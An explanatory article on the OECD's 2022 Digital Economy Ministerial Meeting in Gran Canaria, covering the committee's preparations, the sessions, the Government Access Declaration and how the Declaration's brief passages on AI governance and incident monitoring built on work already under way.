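# The OECD's 2022 Digital Economy Ministerial Meeting in Gran Canaria and Its Declaration

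## The committee and its preparations, up to November 2022

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is an intergovernmental body in Paris where 38 member countries compare policies and negotiate common standards. In December 2022 it held a meeting of digital ministers on the Spanish island of Gran Canaria. There, all 38 members, the European Union and four other countries (Bulgaria, Croatia, Peru and Romania) adopted the *Declaration on a Trusted, Sustainable and Inclusive Digital Future* (2022). Most of the Declaration concerns topics other than artificial intelligence (AI), such as broadband, privacy and the safety of children online. But ministers also asked the OECD's digital policy committee to support frameworks for governing AI and to monitor AI incidents, meaning events in which an AI system causes harm.

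The committee has since worked on both, but some of this work had started before the ministers met, and the committee that received their instructions had also prepared the meeting. How much of the work the Declaration caused, and how much it merely endorsed, depends a good deal on what was already under way by the autumn of 2022.

### How the committee works

The OECD dates from 1961 and grew out of an organisation that helped administer the Marshall Plan. A Council of member governments heads the organisation and sets up committees under Article 9 of its founding convention. According to the OECD's guide to these committees, they create their own working parties and expert groups. The digital committee began in 1982 as the Committee for Information, Computer and Communications Policy, according to the OECD's *In-Depth Evaluation of the Committee on Digital Economy Policy* (2021). It became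 the Committee on Digital Economy Policy (CDEP) in 2014.

The committee consists of government delegates, who meet twice a year and plan their work and budget two years at a time. OECD staff, known as the Secretariat, research and draft the papers; delegates comment on them and approve them by consensus. The committee produces mostly analysis, along with draft standards that it sends up to the Council.

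Four outside bodies advise the delegates: BIAC for business, TUAC for trade unions, CSISAC for civil society and ITAC for the Internet's technical community. Their representatives take part in the committee's discussions, which is more than many international organisations allow, but governments make the decisions. Chris Buckridge, writing for the RIPE NCC, an Internet address registry that participates through ITAC, notes that the advisers do not have an equal voice.

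Every few years the committee meets at ministerial level. According to CSISAC's guide to the OECD for civil society groups, the committee proposes the meeting, and the Council agrees to it, sets the place, date and broad topic, and appoints a chair. The committee then consults governments and stakeholders, settles the agenda, and prepares background papers for the ministers to read and texts for them to adopt. CSISAC says the adopted texts then become the main reference for the committee's next programme of work and budget.

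Ministers could use a declaration to give the committee new work. But the committee prepares the text, so a request from ministers may well describe a project the committee is already working on.

### What the instruments bind anyone to do

The OECD had developed around 460 legal instruments by 2022, and they vary widely in force. Its legal directorate sorts them into five categories, three of which matter here.

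A Decision is the strongest OECD instrument. The Council adopts it, and it legally binds every member that did not abstain. A Recommendation also comes from the Council, but it is a political commitment without legal force. The OECD expects adherents (the countries or bodies that have signed up, whether or not they are members) to do their best to implement it. This expectation has some practical effect. Members that do not intend to implement a Recommendation usually abstain when the Council adopts it, the OECD observes in an explanation attached to its *Ministerial Declaration on Consumer Protection in the Context of Electronic Commerce* (1998).

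A ministerial declaration belongs to a weaker category, the "Substantive Outcome Document". The individual countries present, not the Council, adopt it at or after a meeting. It usually sets out general principles or long-term goals and has what the OECD calls "a solemn character". The OECD's description of this category includes no expectation of best efforts like the one that comes with a Recommendation.

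CSISAC's guide goes further, claiming that ministerial texts go to the Council for adoption and then bind the whole organisation and its members. This may be true of some texts that ministers endorse, but it does not match the OECD's own account of declarations. The Gran Canaria Declaration does not oblige any government to regulate AI in a particular way. If it had an effect, it was most likely on the committee's own agenda.

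### Earlier ministerials and the AI Principles

Earlier digital ministerials have both prompted new OECD work and endorsed work already under way. In Ottawa in October 1998, 29 member countries and 11 non-members met to discuss electronic commerce, and the OECD (1999) lists declarations on privacy, consumer protection and authentication among the results. The consumer declaration urged the OECD to finish the guidelines its Consumer Policy Committee was already drafting by the end of 1999.

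The June 2008 Seoul meeting on the future of the Internet economy changed who could take part in the committee's work. In his closing remarks, the OECD's Secretary-General recommended a formal role for civil society and the technical community. According to the EFF, a digital rights group, the committee accepted proposals for CSISAC (civil society) and ITAC (the technical community) that December. ITAC dates its recognition by the Council to 15 January 2009.

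Ministers next met in Cancún in June 2016, where they adopted the OECD's *Declaration on the Digital Economy* (2016). The declaration does not mention AI. Its examples of emerging technologies are the Internet of Things, cloud computing, the digital transformation of manufacturing and data analytics. CSISAC (2016) did raise the subject in a statement on the closing day, warning about "the use of artificial intelligence for secretive decisions" that affect people's rights.

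Less than three years later the committee had an AI standard ready. The Council, meeting at ministerial level, adopted the Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence on 22 May 2019 on the committee's proposal. Interoperable Europe's *OECD Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes it as the first intergovernmental standard on AI. The principles in it, usually called the OECD AI Principles, are that AI systems should:

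- benefit people and the planet;
- respect human rights and democratic values, including privacy and fairness;
- be transparent and explainable;
- be robust, secure and safe;
- have people or organisations who are accountable for their proper functioning.

The Recommendation also sets out five policy areas for governments: research funding, a digital ecosystem for AI, an enabling policy environment, skills and labour markets, and international co-operation. The OECD's 36 members at the time signed up, as did Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania, according to AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). In June 2019 the leaders of the G20, the group of large economies, welcomed a set of AI principles drawn from the OECD's.

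So the committee did its best-known work on AI without a ministerial declaration that named AI. It then set up a working party on AI governance, which began work in 2022, before the Gran Canaria meeting. AI was therefore already on the committee's agenda before the Declaration. It is harder to tell whether the Declaration changed the pace or direction of the work.

### The evaluation of 2009–2020

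The OECD evaluators took a favourable view, with some reservations, of the committee's work and its effect on governments from 2009 to 2020. On a nine-point scale, they rated the committee's relevance "High", the quality of its products "High to Very High" and its effectiveness "Medium to High". They rated its functioning "Highly Satisfactory", the second-best of five grades. Over the period, members went from ranking the digital economy as a medium priority for the OECD to treating it as a high one.

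Effectiveness received the lowest of the three marks on the nine-point scale, and the evidence behind it was mixed. The OECD's programme implementation reports showed only "moderate" direct policy impact, but policymakers told the evaluators in interviews that the committee spotted new issues early and often published analysis before their own governments or other international organisations did. The evaluators also credited the committee with getting governments to treat digitalisation as a matter for economic and social policy as a whole, and with producing standards that others took up. Their leading example was the AI Recommendation, and they thought other committees could learn from the way it had involved stakeholders.

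These two findings can both be true, since a committee can be early and well regarded and still change few laws. The interviews are also weaker evidence on this point, because officials who know a committee well enough to discuss it are likely to be the ones who find it useful.

The evaluators were more worried about who came to the meetings. Fewer "capital-based" delegates attended than in the three years before the review period. These are officials who travel from ministries at home, rather than diplomats posted to the OECD in Paris. Their absence matters because nearly everything the committee produces is voluntary, and ministries at home have to turn it into policy. The evaluators made five recommendations, the first of which was that the committee find out why these delegates' attendance had dropped and act on the causes. The others dealt with gender equality and the UN's development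 goals, communication, keeping delegates informed about joint projects with other committees, and periodic reviews of civil society's role. None called for a ministerial meeting, though that is one way to get the attention of national governments.

### The AI background paper

Secretariat staff wrote a paper for the ministers, *Harnessing the power of AI and emerging technologies* (Perset, Reimsbach-Kounatze and colleagues, 2022), which is the clearest record of the committee's thinking on AI just before Gran Canaria. The paper covers AI and "immersive" technologies, such as virtual reality and the metaverse, because the meeting had a session on each. The committee approved it by written procedure on 26 October 2022, and it is dated 15 November.

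The authors call AI a general-purpose technology. This is an economists' term for a technology that, like electricity, finds uses in every sector, and it does not refer to a general-purpose AI model, a single model that can do many tasks. They argue that AI depends on four "enablers", and that governments need policies for each:

- **Data.** A few companies and countries control large data sets, while rules on access differ between policy fields and between countries. More sharing brings larger benefits and larger risks.
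- **Machine learning models.** These learn patterns from examples or by trial and error, and they account for much of the progress in language processing, computer vision and robotics.
- **Connectivity.** AI services need fast and responsive networks. Gigabit connections made up 4% of fixed broadband in the OECD in December 2020, up from 2.6% a year earlier.
- **Computational power.** Deep neural networks, the dominant kind of model since about 2010, need far more computation than older methods and run best on specialised chips.

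Perset and colleagues say that policymakers had paid less attention to computing power than to data. They warn of an "AI compute divide" between those who can afford to train large AI models and those who cannot. The divide can open up within a country, for example between companies and universities, or between rich and developing countries. As a first step, they propose finding a way to measure how much AI computing capacity a country has. A paper on that was already on the OECD's list of forthcoming publications. They also warn that the supply chain is fragile, noting that five semiconductor companies took half of the industry's global revenue in 2018.

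Much of the paper's discussion of governance describes what the OECD had already built, including its framework for classifying AI systems, published earlier in 2022. The framework sorts systems by their technical characteristics and policy implications so that regulators can concentrate on the risks of a given use, such as safety and privacy for a self-driving car. Perset and colleagues expected governments to use it for registers of AI systems, rules in particular sectors, and risk assessments and incident reports that work across borders. The committee therefore already had at least one component when ministers asked in December for help with frameworks for governing AI.

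The background paper states that the OECD and partner organisations "are developing a global AI Incidents Tracker". It was to collect cases in which AI systems had caused harm or nearly done so, with details of the data, model, task and context, so that regulators could see which uses had gone wrong and why. Ministers received the same information in a two-page brief, the OECD's *Harnessing the power of AI and emerging technologies* (2022).

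Work on definitions had also begun. According to the foreword of the OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024), members of an OECD expert group discussed earlier versions of that report at informal workshops between July and October 2022. The organisation behind the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of such cases, says it gave input on definitions to the OECD's working group on classification and risk. In *Tracking AI incidents can help protect citizens from the risks of AI*, Perset (2022) argued publicly for tracking incidents, citing biased algorithms and fatal accidents with autonomous vehicles. The incident work was therefore at least five months old when ministers called for it in the Declaration, though they may have given it priority or protected its budget.

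The paper also describes planned guidance for companies on due diligence, the process by which a company identifies and deals with harm that its operations or products might cause. The OECD already had guidelines on responsible conduct for multinational enterprises, with accompanying due diligence guidance, and was working on applying both to AI. The paper suggests that companies would be attracted by a single international approach backed by governments.

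Perset and colleagues say almost nothing about generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content. They mention chatbots, and refer to "large-scale AI models" when they discuss the compute divide. Their reference list includes a 2022 paper on large generative models that they never cite in the text. The risks they list for AI include discrimination, polarisation, job losses, surveillance and the concentration of power, but not fabricated text or images. They do devote a section to immersive environments.

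The timing only partly explains this. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, five weeks after the committee approved the paper, but the image generators DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion were both open to the public by the end of September. The paper was also written under the 2019 definition of AI, which lists a system's outputs as "predictions, recommendations or decisions" and omits content. The Council revised that definition in November 2023.

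## The meeting of 13 to 15 December 2022

Ministers met at the ExpoMeloneras conference centre, in the south of Gran Canaria, for the OECD's fourth digital ministerial and the first in Europe. The fullest record is the OECD's *Chair's summary* (2022). Nadia Calviño, Spain's First Vice-President and economy minister, chaired the meeting and issued the summary under her own responsibility, so governments did not agree its text. The summary rarely names the people whose views it reports, and a view it attributes to "panellists" may have been held by one person or by many.

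### Participants and the war in Ukraine

All 38 OECD members and the European Union took part. Brazil, Bulgaria, Croatia, the Dominican Republic, Egypt, Peru and Romania also sent representatives, and Ukraine joined by video. The Council of Europe and two UN agencies, the ITU and UNESCO, attended as observers.

Figures for total attendance differ. La Moncloa, the Spanish prime minister's office, expected about a thousand people, according to its *Spain welcomes 50 ministerial delegations to define the future of the Digital Economy* (2022). In *What is the OECD's new commitment to the digital economy?*, Paloma Villa Mateos of the telecoms company Telefónica later put the number at more than 500. The higher figure may include visitors to a public programme on digitalisation in the same building.

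Denmark, Japan, Türkiye, the United Kingdom and the United States served as vice-chairs. Of these five countries, only Türkiye had a full minister on the panel that introduced the themes, according to the OECD's speaker list for 14 and 15 December (2022). Japan sent a parliamentary vice-minister, the United States an ambassador at large, and Denmark and the United Kingdom senior civil servants. They were still capital-based officials, the group whose falling attendance at ordinary committee meetings had worried the OECD's evaluators.

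Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 "quietly dominated many sessions", according to Buckridge's *Looking Back on the OECD Digital Economy Ministerial*. The OECD's *2022 Ministerial Council Meeting Draft Statement* (2022), written for a meeting in June, had called the war "a flagrant violation of international law". In Gran Canaria, Ukraine's digital minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, told the opening session by video how online public services built in peacetime had helped people get state support during the war. Buckridge also reports that Nathaniel Fick, the American ambassador, said Vladimir Putin had given OECD countries an "opportunity" to commit jointly to a global, "human-centric" Internet.

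### The stakeholder day

The OECD's four advisory bodies organised the programme for 13 December. Carme Artigas, Spain's state secretary for digitalisation and AI, and Ulrik Vestergaard Knudsen, an OECD Deputy Secretary-General, spoke at the opening. The OECD's *Programme* for 13 December (2022) lists twelve speakers for a roundtable on AI later that morning. Four came from business: Amazon Web Services, IKEA, the travel technology firm Amadeus and BIAC. Most of the others came from non-profit groups and public bodies. They included Karine Perset, head of the OECD's AI Policy Observatory and first-named author of the background paper on AI.

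BIAC, also known as Business at OECD, came to the meeting with the most detailed requests on AI, which it set out in *A Business Vision for our Digital Future* (2022). It asked for "a globally coherent framework for responsible AI" that would build on the OECD AI Principles and focus on the riskier uses. It wanted governance frameworks to work together across borders, include impact assessments and follow international technical standards. It also asked governments not to stifle early-stage technologies and to make more use of regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under a regulator's supervision.

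The committee could meet most of these requests by continuing its existing work. Companies that sell in many countries also have an interest in a single approach, especially a voluntary one.

The technical community worried more about the Internet splitting into national or regional networks. Speakers from the RIPE NCC, the Internet Society and ICANN, which co-ordinates the Internet's domain names, discussed that risk, including the effect of economic sanctions. ITAC did address AI in the session *Trust in the digital space* (OECD, 2022), which covered the automated production of complex content, fake human behaviour online and possible countermeasures. After the event, Buckridge wrote that the agenda's focus on AI regulation was "remarkably timely" and singled out AI's effect on disinformation as an urgent and complex problem.

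The World Privacy Forum and the Association for Civil Rights led the civil society delegation. The World Privacy Forum's *OECD Digital Economy Ministerial Meeting* lists roundtables on AI and on the combined green and digital transition among the delegation's events. But CSISAC's formal statement in Gran Canaria was about government access to data.

Trade unions barely appear in the record. TUAC was one of the day's four organisers, yet none of the listed speakers came from a union. TUAC's news list for July 2022 to January 2023 has no item on the meeting, and its entry for 13 December is about inflation. Three years earlier, in *OECD Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence calls for a "fair transition"*, TUAC had welcomed the AI Principles because they recognised that workers affected by AI need a fair transition, with social dialogue (talks between employers, unions and governments) as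 a means of achieving it.

### The opening on 14 December

Calviño opened the ministerial itself the next morning with the OECD's Secretary-General, Mathias Cormann, and the president of the Canary Islands, Ángel Víctor Torres. Spain's prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, spoke by video. The vice-chairs then introduced the four themes: the foundations of the digital economy (such as security and data flows), better societies, people's rights and safety online, and AI together with other emerging technologies.

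Spain used the meeting to promote digital rights, the idea that people's offline rights deserve equal protection online. Its ambassador to the OECD, Manuel Escudero, had told La Moncloa that the organisation was moving from a "defensive" approach, concerned with network security and misinformation, to a positive one that looked at the opportunities of the Internet and AI. The results presented that morning only partly fit this description.

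At the meeting, the OECD launched four Recommendations on digital security, which the Chair's summary describes as "recently adopted". One sets out principles for how organisations should manage security risks. The other three advise governments on national strategies, the security of digital products and services, and the handling of vulnerabilities (flaws that attackers can exploit). In an afternoon session, panellists wanted governments to implement the Recommendation on vulnerabilities quickly to make supply chains more resilient.

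The OECD also presented the results of a data governance project that the committee had led with four other OECD committees. The results were two books, five papers and an online collection of indicators, covering topics such as how to measure the value of data and how to make national data policies consistent. The OECD launched French and Hebrew versions of the Going Digital Toolkit, its website for comparing countries' digital performance.

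### The Government Access Declaration

Over a closed lunch, the 38 members and the European Union adopted the OECD's *Declaration on Government Access to Personal Data Held by Private Sector Entities* (2022). The Government Access Declaration deals with police and intelligence services that obtain personal data from companies. It sets out seven principles:

- **Legal basis.** Binding law sets the purposes, conditions and limits of access.
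- **Legitimate aims.** Governments seek data only for specified and lawful ends, and never to suppress dissent.
- **Approvals.** The law lays down when officials need prior approval, with stricter requirements for more serious intrusions and defined exceptions for emergencies.
- **Data handling.** Only authorised staff handle the data, and they keep it no longer than the law allows.
- **Transparency.** The public can read the general rules, and companies may publish total numbers of requests.
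- **Oversight.** Bodies such as courts, parliamentary committees and independent authorities check that agencies comply.
- **Redress.** Individuals can obtain remedies for violations, within limits that protect secret operations.

The principles describe what the members say they already do. They were a response to a practical problem with sending personal data across borders, which *Gentlemen's Rules for Reading Each Other's Mail* (Propp, 2023) explains. After the European Union's highest court ruled in *Schrems II* in 2020, companies sending personal data from the EU to the United States found it harder to satisfy European regulators that American law sufficiently limited government access to the data. A public list of shared safeguards might make such transfers easier to defend.

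The committee began work in February 2021. Experts from 33 members and the European Union eventually joined the drafting group, which met 18 times. According to Propp, the talks broke down for a time in mid-2021, mainly because the United States and the European Union disagreed about "direct access", in which an agency takes data held abroad without the company's knowledge. The final text covers access within a country's own territory and legal orders that make companies hand over data held elsewhere, but it appears not to cover direct access.

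The United States also wanted the text to say that members should not restrict data flows to a country that follows the principles. The European Union resisted because this would in effect have obliged it to approve transfers to the United States. Under the compromise, governments take a country's implementation of the principles into account "as a positive contribution". Propp doubts that the EU's court will give the text formal weight, though he thinks it may help politically. He also thinks it is fair to ask how much of a breakthrough the text was, because democracies can look self-congratulatory when they declare that their existing practices protect human rights.

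Business was enthusiastic about the text. USCIB (2022), BIAC's American affiliate, called it "ground-breaking" and said its members had contributed evidence and recommendations to two years of "multilateral and multistakeholder discussions".

Civil society described the process very differently. In a statement on the day of adoption, CSISAC (2022) said that the talks had begun openly but that the OECD shut it out after a single meeting in 2021, apart from one briefing in the summer of 2022. It had "meaningful concerns" about an unfinished draft it had seen, and it first saw the final text on publication. CSISAC accepted that negotiations involving intelligence officials were sensitive, but it saw no legitimate reason to withhold the text from it once governments had agreed on the substance. It asked the OECD to write formal procedures for consulting stakeholders on such subjects.

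Propp suggests that the Secretariat probably feared leaks. According to the Chair's summary, Cormann credited stakeholders, governments and OECD staff at the launch with helping to reach the agreement. The summary does not mention CSISAC's complaint. The Government Access Declaration does "note" stakeholders' calls for work on related practices, such as agencies buying personal data on the open market, but it makes no commitment to do that work.

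The dispute also shows a limit to the openness the committee was known for. The evaluators had praised the way it involved stakeholders in writing the AI Recommendation, and CSISAC itself said it treasured the committee's normal procedures, but those procedures were not followed on this subject, which governments considered sensitive.

### The AI panel

The remaining work took place in 13 parallel sessions, which the OECD's *Ministerial Programme* (2022) spread over two days:

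| Time | Subjects |
|---|---|
| 14 December, 15:30–16:45 | Misinformation and disinformation; rights in the digital age; the OECD AI Principles |
| 14 December, 17:15–18:30 | Digital security; connectivity; the Going Digital Toolkit; immersive technologies |
| 15 December, 9:30–10:45 | Cross-border data flows; the green transition; online safety |
| 15 December, 11:15–12:30 | Online platforms; digital divides; consumers |

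The AI panel met two weeks after ChatGPT's public release. The OECD (2022) had described the panel as a chance to review the AI Principles after three years and discuss priorities. Its planned topics were AI risk and accountability, regulatory sandboxes, language technologies, and computing power and climate.

According to the Chair's summary, panellists cited ChatGPT as an example of the "great progress" of generative AI and argued that policies, institutions and regulation had to stay flexible enough to adapt. They observed that AI regulation so far had assumed a system with a specific purpose in a given context, and that general-purpose AI systems might need new frameworks.

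A regulator can set requirements for software that screens job applicants because its purpose is known. The developer of a chatbot may not know whether a customer will use it to screen applicants, write advertisements or answer medical questions, and it is unclear which requirements should apply before anyone has chosen a use. The OECD's own framework for classifying AI systems also starts from a given use, so the panel's point challenged the committee's tools as well as national laws.

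In the Chair's summary, the panel did not take this idea very far. According to the same paragraph, "a fairly small proportion of AI applications" pose risks to fundamental rights and safety. Setting priorities by application is reasonable when each one is a separate product, but less helpful when thousands of applications, some harmless and some not, use the same model.

Panellists pointed to the "tremendous growth" in the computing power AI required and to its dependence on access to semiconductors. They thought cloud services could help meet the demand while using energy more efficiently and drawing on renewable sources. They also wanted governments and others to invest in AI education and technical skills to prepare for changes in the labour market. The summary of the panel does not mention social dialogue, the part of the AI Principles that TUAC had valued most.

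Panellists saw an "urgent need" for risk management and impact assessments that work across borders. Without them, a company might have to reassess the same system under each country's method. The panellists asked the OECD to help make risk management and incident reporting interoperable, citing efficiency and lower costs. BIAC had made a similar request on risk management. Perset had publicly made a broader case for incident reporting, arguing that records of past harm help protect people from future harm.

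The committee already knew most of this, including the tracking of incidents, from its background paper. Panellists also told the OECD to "continue" building evidence through its existing working party on AI governance, AI Policy Observatory and network of experts. The request for frameworks suited to general-purpose systems was the main new idea, and it owed more to the release of ChatGPT than to anything the OECD had prepared.

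Generative AI also came up in the session on disinformation, which ran at the same time as the AI panel. Panellists said it had given people who spread false content more ways to create and circulate it. They also thought AI could help counter such content, but debated what this would mean for privacy. They suggested that the committee measure disinformation across countries and possibly run a separate project on the effects of generative AI and the solutions it might offer. This was a more concrete proposal for new work on generative AI than any from the AI panel.

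The other session under the AI theme was a workshop on immersive technologies. It began with a video of Korea and Spain meeting in a virtual setting. Participants largely agreed that human-centred and rights-oriented principles, such as the OECD AI Principles, could guide these technologies too.

### The last day

AI was a side topic in the sessions of 15 December. Speakers on the green transition discussed how digital tools could save energy and how much energy and raw material these tools consume. They agreed that policymakers lacked good data on this consumption. The consumer panel discussed future work on using AI to detect problems online.

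Ministers and heads of delegation then discussed and adopted the Declaration on a Trusted, Sustainable and Inclusive Digital Future over another closed lunch. Brazil, the Dominican Republic, Egypt and Ukraine took part in the meeting but did not adopt the Declaration. Villa Mateos says the text took months of work, and the agenda had the last parallel sessions running until 12:30, when lunch was due to start or already under way. The panels are therefore unlikely to have changed the text much. Governments had probably settled most of what it says about AI before they heard the panel's views on ChatGPT.

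At the public closing session, Artigas presented the Chair's summary and Knudsen the Declaration. The OECD also announced a Global Forum on Technology, where governments, including those of non-member countries, would discuss emerging technologies with companies, unions, academics, civil society and technical experts. It said the forum would address gaps in existing forums, and gave quantum computing, semiconductors and synthetic biology as examples of possible subjects. The examples did not include AI, which already had its own working party and network of experts at the OECD.

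The forum had a name and a purpose but no agenda yet. At the press conference, Knudsen said that countries had given themselves "five or six months" to settle the topics, according to La Voz de Lanzarote's *The OECD agrees in the Canary Islands to create a global forum* (2022). He expected most meetings to be in Paris and thanked Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States for their "generous" contributions. The committee's delegates were due to meet separately the next day, 16 December.

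## What the Declaration says, and its passages on AI

The Declaration ministers adopted on 15 December fills five pages in the OECD's official version. After a preamble, governments make 15 commitments and then call on the OECD to do 19 things. The text mentions AI in five places, but only one of them, a single sentence among the 19 calls, is solely about AI.

The OECD publishes the Declaration with a background note, which is not part of the adopted text. The note gives three purposes: to keep the OECD "the go-to place for evidence-based policy making" on the digital economy, to "showcase the rich and vast work" of the committee since 2016, and to set out how the OECD can help governments in future. Two of these concern the OECD's standing and past work, which is unsurprising because the committee prepared the text.

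### The adherents

Besides the OECD members and the European Union, only Bulgaria, Croatia, Peru and Romania adhered to the Declaration. The Chair's summary gives no reason why Brazil, the Dominican Republic, Egypt and Ukraine took part in the meeting without adhering.

Earlier declarations had a more varied group of adherents. Egypt and Indonesia adhered to the Seoul text, published by the OECD (2008), and to the Cancún text of 2016. India and Senegal also adhered in Seoul, and Argentina and Ecuador did so in Cancún. In 2022 Peru was the only adherent from outside both Europe and the OECD, and 25 of the 42 adhering countries belonged to the European Union.

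### From the war in Ukraine to the calls on the OECD

The ministers first condemn Russia's invasion of Ukraine as a violation of international law, recall the OECD Council's decision of 8 March 2022 to suspend Russia and Belarus from OECD bodies, and declare their solidarity with Ukraine. They also condemn disinformation campaigns, Internet shutdowns by governments, and attacks on networks and technology supply chains. They then restate their commitment to human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

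In Gran Canaria, ministers promised to tackle the governance of emerging technologies through discussions "among democracies", whereas in Cancún ministers had said that their vision relied on "the participation of all countries".

Next, ministers welcome the results presented at the meeting: the four Recommendations on digital security, the data governance project and the Government Access Declaration. None of these is specifically about AI.

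The 15 commitments begin with human rights and the governance of new technologies, followed by connectivity, competition, supply chains and digital divides. Later ones cover disinformation, online safety, children, digital security and consumers, and the last cover data governance, privacy, cross-border data flows and the environment. None sets a numerical target or a deadline.

The 19 calls address many of the same topics, but some are more specific. Ministers ask the OECD to review its Recommendation on principles for Internet policy making and to "realise" a Global Forum on Technology Governance. The OECD announced this forum at the meeting under the name "Global Forum on Technology", perhaps because ministers' officials had agreed on the Declaration's text before the name was final.

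Ministers gave the committee more instructions in Gran Canaria than at either earlier meeting. They had made only two brief requests to the OECD in Cancún and 12 in Seoul.

### The brief mentions of AI

The Declaration first mentions AI when ministers acknowledge the committee's work since 2016, including "seminal work" on AI. They do not name the OECD AI Principles. An OECD timeline lists other work they may have had in mind. In 2020 the OECD launched its AI Policy Observatory, its network of experts and a German-led programme on AI and work. In 2021 it published a review of how governments were implementing the AI Principles and a framework for comparing tools for trustworthy AI.

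Governments make only one promise of their own about AI, in their first commitment, on human rights. They promise to advance a digital transformation that includes promoting "trustworthy, secure, responsible and sustainable use" of emerging technologies and AI. It is hard to think of an AI policy that would clearly break this promise. AI is not among the 15 subjects that the OECD's background note lists governments as committing to work on. Governments mainly asked the OECD to do the work on AI.

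Some commitments bear on AI without naming it. Governments promise to use "risk-based approaches" in their policies for emerging technologies, which generally means stricter rules for riskier uses. They also promise agile regulation, co-operation on international standards, better access to "computational infrastructure" and more resilient supply chains for semiconductors. The committee's background paper had treated computing power and chips as conditions for AI.

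One of the Declaration's calls on the OECD mentions AI. It concerns work on the economic effects of digitalisation, including on productivity, competition and jobs. Ministers say this work "may address" eight topics, including AI, so the committee could have left AI out. They also do not mention social dialogue, which TUAC had praised in the AI Principles.

Ministers also call for better measurement, and want the OECD to concentrate on areas that are hard to measure with traditional methods, such as the value of data and "advancements in research and the use of AI". Firms that use AI in a way that matters to their business, for example, are harder to count than broadband subscriptions. The OECD was already trying other data sources. Perset and colleagues used data from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, to report that the development of open-source AI software had grown by 900%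 between 2015 and 2020. They also cite the OECD's use of LinkedIn profiles to estimate how many workers have AI skills.

### The call on AI

The main passage on AI is just over fifty words long. In it, ministers ask the OECD for guidance on benefiting from AI, for support with frameworks to govern it, and for evidence and monitoring.

The guidance should help countries benefit from AI "across all sectors". The OECD would write it, and national ministries would decide whether to use it. The instruction to work with other OECD committees applies to all 19 calls, but it matters most here because a committee of digital policy officials cannot easily advise hospitals or schools on its own. Ministers refer to "countries" in general, so the guidance need not be limited to adherents.

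On governance, ministers ask the OECD to "support the development" of frameworks that are "forward-looking, coherent and implementable" and that manage AI's risks effectively. They neither ask the OECD to write one nor say who should. Several bodies were already writing such frameworks. NIST, the American standards institute, had issued the second draft of its AI risk management framework in August 2022, and the European Union was negotiating its AI Act. Perset and colleagues counted AI strategies and policies in over 60 countries.

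"Coherent" could mean that one country's rules fit together, or that different countries' rules do. BIAC and the AI panel both wanted coherence between countries. The OECD could meet the request by comparing national schemes, agreeing on common terms or drafting a new standard, and these options would have very different effects.

The last part of the call asks the OECD to provide "evidence, foresight, tools and incident monitoring" so that governments can plan and carry out policies for trustworthy AI. This is the easiest part to check later because the OECD has to supply something itself. But "tools" is a loose term, which Perset and colleagues use for almost anything that makes AI more trustworthy, from software to staff training and standards.

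Incident monitoring is more definite, but ministers do not say what counts as an incident. They also do not promise to report incidents themselves or to make companies do so. Without such reports, the OECD would have to find cases in other ways.

Most of this part follows the committee's existing plans. The background paper has a section on building an evidence base, which announces the incidents tracker, and another on sharing tools. Only foresight, the study of how a technology might develop, has no section of its own.

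The call on AI gives little hint that work on incident monitoring already existed. On digital security, ministers ask for "further policy guidance", and on disinformation they ask the OECD to "expand the evidence base". The words "further" and "expand" make clear that work on those subjects had already begun. The call on AI contains no such word, so someone who read only the Declaration could easily conclude that ministers had thought of incident monitoring themselves.

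### What "general purpose technology" means

The call describes AI as a "general purpose technology". Ministers used the phrase in the economists' sense, as the background paper had, and the words that follow it, "across all sectors", fit that meaning. The phrase covers AI as a whole, including narrow systems that do only one job, such as reading X-rays, and not just general-purpose models like the one behind ChatGPT, which had come out two weeks earlier.

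The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe later wrote that AI could become a general-purpose technology with effects "across a wide range of sectors". The phrase also appears in the part of the call about benefits. If ministers had meant powerful multi-purpose models, they would more likely have mentioned them alongside risks.

Governments knew about the other meaning. On 6 December the Council of the European Union, where EU governments negotiate laws, agreed its position on the AI Act. It added a section on AI systems that people can use for many purposes, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Council general approach on AI Act including local operations requirement*. The panel in Gran Canaria also discussed such systems, but the Declaration does not mention them, or the most advanced models of any kind.

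### How much the text demands

The call on AI gives tasks to the OECD but none to governments. It has no deadline or budget, and it does not oppose any particular use of AI. The Declaration does not require a review of its own implementation.

The Declaration's lack of a budget matters less than its lack of deadlines. Neither the Seoul nor the Cancún declaration set a budget, and the committee settles its spending separately, every two years. But ministers had set deadlines before, as in Ottawa, where they gave the OECD until the end of 1999 to finish its consumer guidelines.

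Review clauses have also led to actual reviews. Ministers in Seoul asked for a review of progress within three years, and the OECD's *Review of the Seoul Declaration for the Future of the Internet Economy* (2013) came out after five. The AI Recommendation requires the committee to report to the Council after five years, according to an explanatory text by the OECD (2024). An assessment by the OECD (2024) followed on time. The Gran Canaria Declaration has no such clause, so nobody has to establish whether the OECD did what ministers asked.

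The lack of any prohibition is easier to defend. Nine days earlier, EU governments had agreed a position on a draft law for the EU that included a ban on AI systems posing "unacceptable risk", as Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Council general approach on AI Act including service access restrictions* records. A similar ban in the Declaration would have required the United States, Japan and the other non-EU adherents to accept a European list of forbidden uses that the Europeans were still negotiating.

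The wording was probably broad because 42 countries and the EU had to agree on it. It also meant the committee could take up general-purpose models without asking ministers for new instructions, since "frameworks for governing artificial intelligence" can cover a chatbot as well as a system that scores loan applications. The background paper's list of AI risks did not include fabricated text or images, so if ministers had copied that list into the Declaration, the committee's mandate would have been outdated within months.

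Consensus can still produce detailed texts. The Government Access Declaration, adopted the day before, sets out fairly detailed principles, though they took almost two years to draft. Governments might have agreed on something more precise about AI if they had spent as long on it, but few may have seen the need when the AI Principles already existed. Those who wanted binding rules could look elsewhere, such as to the Council of Europe, which opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The Council's Parliamentary Assembly calls it the first international treaty of its kind.

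This breadth is reasonable for an instruction to a committee, but it leaves most of the choices to the committee and the Secretariat. Almost anything they later produced on AI would count as a response.

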